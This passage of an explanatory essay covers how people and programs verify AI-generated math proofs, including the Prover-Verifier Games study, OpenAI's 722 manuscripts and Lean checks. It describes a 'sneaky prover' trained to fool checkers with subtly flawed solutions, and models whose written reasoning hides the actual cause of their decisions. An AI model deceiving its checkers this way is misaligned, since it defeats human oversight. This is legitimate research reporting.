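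All these proofs require someone to work out the network's mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a program that learns to describe the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared list of features. The proof passes through the layers in order and limits the error in each:

$$\text{error in this layer}\le K\cdot(\text{error in the layer before})+\text{new error}.$$

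Here $K$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If $K$ were 3 in every layer, an error could grow 59,049-fold over ten layers. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the limits on error are tight enough to prove something within some single layers, but too loose to prove anything about the whole network.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 80%. This makes the explanation simpler and easier to use in a proof, but the crosscoder's description of the network's activity became about 20% less accurate.

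*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests explanations of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Researchers often explain such a model through a simpler stand-in whose features have readable labels, and trust that it behaves like the original. Ladner and Althoff proved a limit on how far a stand-in for one layer could depart from GPT-2 when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms. Retraining the stand-in with this test in mind reduced that limit by about 90%. Yet of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 under every such replacement, though more may stay than they could prove. Their verifier could not handle all of GPT-2 at once, so they checked each layer separately.

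## Do people understand and correctly check the witnesses machines give them?

The guarantees described so far hold only if the verifier does every check correctly. Programs do this unless they have bugs, but people skip steps, get tired and run out of time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well people check a language model's written solutions and tested whether training can make those solutions easier to check. They call this ease of checking *legibility*.

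### Forty-five seconds per solution

Paid contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was correct, which is enough time for four steps at ten seconds each. They had to judge the solution itself, not just the final answer.

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding only right answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and the later ones were largely unintelligible. Before this training, the contractors could reliably tell the model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Afterwards, they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

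The second method trains the model against a verifier, which is a much smaller model. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the earlier rounds.
2. The large model, called the prover, plays one of two roles. As a *helpful* prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a *sneaky* prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

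The sneaky solutions then become training material for the next verifier, so the same tricks are less likely to work again.

By the last round, the contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the model had then. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. They think they may have overestimated it, because the same text served as both the model's working and its proof. Accuracy might fall less if one model solved the problem without having to make its working legible and a second model wrote up the result.

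The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one small flaw. In one late example, it mistranslated the words of the problem into an equation. The contractors caught fewer of these errors as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, this kind of training makes honest solutions easier to check but also produces a model better at fooling people.

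The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people. Their experiment does not show whether this would still be true if models got much further ahead of people.

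The method also needs problems with known answers, since the rewards depend on whether a solution is right. Many of these problems are easy enough that a contractor could solve them herself in a minute or two. Research mathematics is a harder test, because few people can solve the problems and nobody knows the answers in advance.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a model's attempts at ten research problems and says that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Eight months later, on 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts at once, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an unreleased model largely generated them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that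 a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

A witness should take far less work to check than to find, but for a person reading these manuscripts the opposite may be true. If a specialist spent one 40-hour week on each, all 722 would take nearly 14 years. The main difficulty is not their length but that a single line can take hours to understand. One of OpenAI's later proofs has 1,147 pages of about 30 lines each, and a person who could read each line in ten seconds would finish it in less than three 40-hour weeks.

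A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. It says its own audit found the problems, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports.

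OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted by Fortnow (2026) in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a list of the results on computer science and related fields. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, the proof-checking program that also confirmed the counts of Latin squares. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Both figures can be right, because the main result in a family of papers may have a Lean proof while the companion papers do not.

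Mathematicians have given mixed verdicts on the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. None of these figures counts the results that mathematicians outside the company have confirmed.

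Some specialists could not follow the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. In an article that Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* republished, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the citations of other people's work in the papers he looked at.

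These are individual reactions, and nobody chose the readers or the papers at random. But the readers were experts and had much longer than 45 seconds. They had trouble even though the model, unlike SAT solvers, had written its arguments as papers for people to read.

### What a Lean check settles

Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it, from definitions or from axioms. If someone leaves a gap, they have to mark it with the word "sorry", and Lean flags it. In August OpenAI had published proofs of ten other results, and according to Quartz (2026), their Lean files contained no "sorry" at all. A Lean check leaves several other things for people to confirm:

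| Possible problem | Does the Lean check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A step does not follow | yes |
| A step is missing | yes |
| The formal statement differs from the claim in words | no |
| The paper gives a different argument from the Lean proof | no |
| The result is already known, or unimportant | no |

The Erdős discrepancy conjecture shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Someone might write it like this, where $f$ gives each natural number a sign:

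$$\text{for all } f \text{ and } C \text{ there are } d \text{ and } k \text{ with}\quad \left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(id)\right|>C.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so this version allows the step $d=0$. The sum is then $f(0)$ added to itself $k$ times, and its absolute value exceeds $C$ once $k>C$. This two-line argument would pass the check, but it has nothing to do with Erdős's question. Requiring $d\ge1$ fixes the statement.

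A reader who knows the problem can catch this slip in a minute without looking at the proof. The great advantage of formal proofs is that a person has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. Konev and Lisitsa did the same kind of checking when they proved by hand that their clauses described the discrepancy problem. But some statements rest on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

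### When the paper and the code differ

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for a solution, calls the problem "apparently" solved and wants a full review.

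A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but one that differs from the written argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

If a paper's argument differs from the one Lean checked, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem but less reason to trust the paper's steps. This matters to anyone who studies the paper to learn the method or use it on another problem, because the check doesn't cover the argument they are reading.

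OpenAI's next claim on a prize problem was about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who examined it privately and released it about a month later. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of the main part mostly check whether the Lean statements match the claims in words.

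A person has to check that the formal statement matches the sentence, but a match does not show that the sentence describes the right problem. Woit rejects some people's claim that the proof solves half of the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI's description of another part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. Woit is a harsh critic who calls the whole announcement a publicity stunt, but anyone who knows the Standard Model can check his point about the Higgs field.

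Simpler definitions leave less room for such disputes. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. Roughly, it says that no method can compute the permanent with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, although such methods exist for the determinant. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but there was no public record yet of a full review by mathematicians. Three such checkers are unlikely to share a bug, so reviewers mainly need to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, whose definitions are far simpler than those of a quantum field theory.

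A person can confirm that the theorem is true without understanding it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the October release, said that its involvement did not validate the results and called publication a first step in the process of human understanding. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on the major results. People edited at least one of the papers, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

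### Simplifications and corrected mistakes

*Explaining Necessary Truths* (Kardeş and DeDeo, 2025) suggests that the reasons people accept for why a theorem is true come from the search for the answer. People cite a step that made the problem simpler or, if they found no such step, a mistake they had to correct. They cannot point to a cause, as they would when explaining a car accident, because nothing in mathematics could have been otherwise.

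One of their examples, with the variables renamed, is a formula with a single solution:

$$(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot c\lor\lnot d)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor d)\land(a\lor\lnot c)\land(b\lor\lnot c\lor\lnot d)\land(c\lor\lnot d)\land(c\lor d)$$

The last two clauses together force $c$ to be true, whatever $d$ is. The third clause then forces $a$ to be true, the first two force $b$ to be false, and the fourth forces $d$ to be false. Someone who solves it this way will probably say that the key is $c$.

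Another person might start by guessing that $d$ is true. The fifth clause then makes $c$ true, the third makes $a$ true, the fourth makes $b$ true, and the first clause fails. She has to go back and make $d$ false, and then the rest follows. She may well explain the solution by saying that $d$ cannot be true. Neither variable comes first logically, so the two explanations differ only because the two people searched differently.

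Kardeş and DeDeo tested the idea by using GPT-4o to simulate human subjects. It solved four-variable formulas in about 32,000 runs and named the variable that was the main reason for each solution. Choosing at random would pick any given variable 25% of the time.

| Possible reason | Named when present | Named when it had no competitor |
|---|---|---|
| A clause that fixes one variable by itself | 52% | 68% |
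| Two clauses that together fix a variable | 35% | 50% |
| A wrong assumption that the run had to correct | 36% | 38% |

The model was also more likely to name a variable that appeared in many clauses. When it had corrected a mistake, it was less likely to cite a simplification, even if one was available.

Kardeş and DeDeo say that this is not evidence about people. They ran the simulation to show that researchers could test the theory, and they leave the human experiments to later work. Instructing the model to keep track of assumptions that turned out to be false may also have influenced the result, and the only record of those assumptions is the model's own account.

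If the theory holds for people, it helps explain why a solver's refutation satisfies nobody. Each line records a corrected mistake, because it rules out a setting that leads to a contradiction. A reader can feel that one such line is a reason, as with $d$, but can't feel that way about 17 million of them. A polished proof, by contrast, usually leaves out the failed attempts from which its author learned why each step was necessary. OpenAI published only abridged summaries of its model's reasoning, and only for 10 of the 372 families.

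### Written reasoning as evidence

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is a witness only if its lines are correct and together prove the answer. It does not matter how the model found them. For example, the pair $-1$ and $3$ proves that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, even if the model guessed the pair.

People also read this text to learn what led the model to its answer, but they can't learn that by checking the lines. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant earns 20,000 dollars and owes 15,000. A clerk can confirm that both figures are correct, but the rejection doesn't follow from them, and they don't show what caused it. The model may have rejected the application because of the applicant's postcode, which doesn't appear in the text.

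Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between a legible solution, which lets a reader check the answer however the model reached it, and an explanation, which describes the model's reasoning whether or not it was correct. They also warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions. That is another argument for their proposal to leave the first model's reasoning alone and train a second model to turn it into a proof. The proof would be easier to check, but readers could not treat it as a record of how the first model thought.

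The Navier–Stokes proof shows that such a gap can arise without anyone planning it. If OpenAI's models did produce two proofs, a mathematician could confirm every line of the paper without knowing the argument in the Lean code or how the models found either proof.
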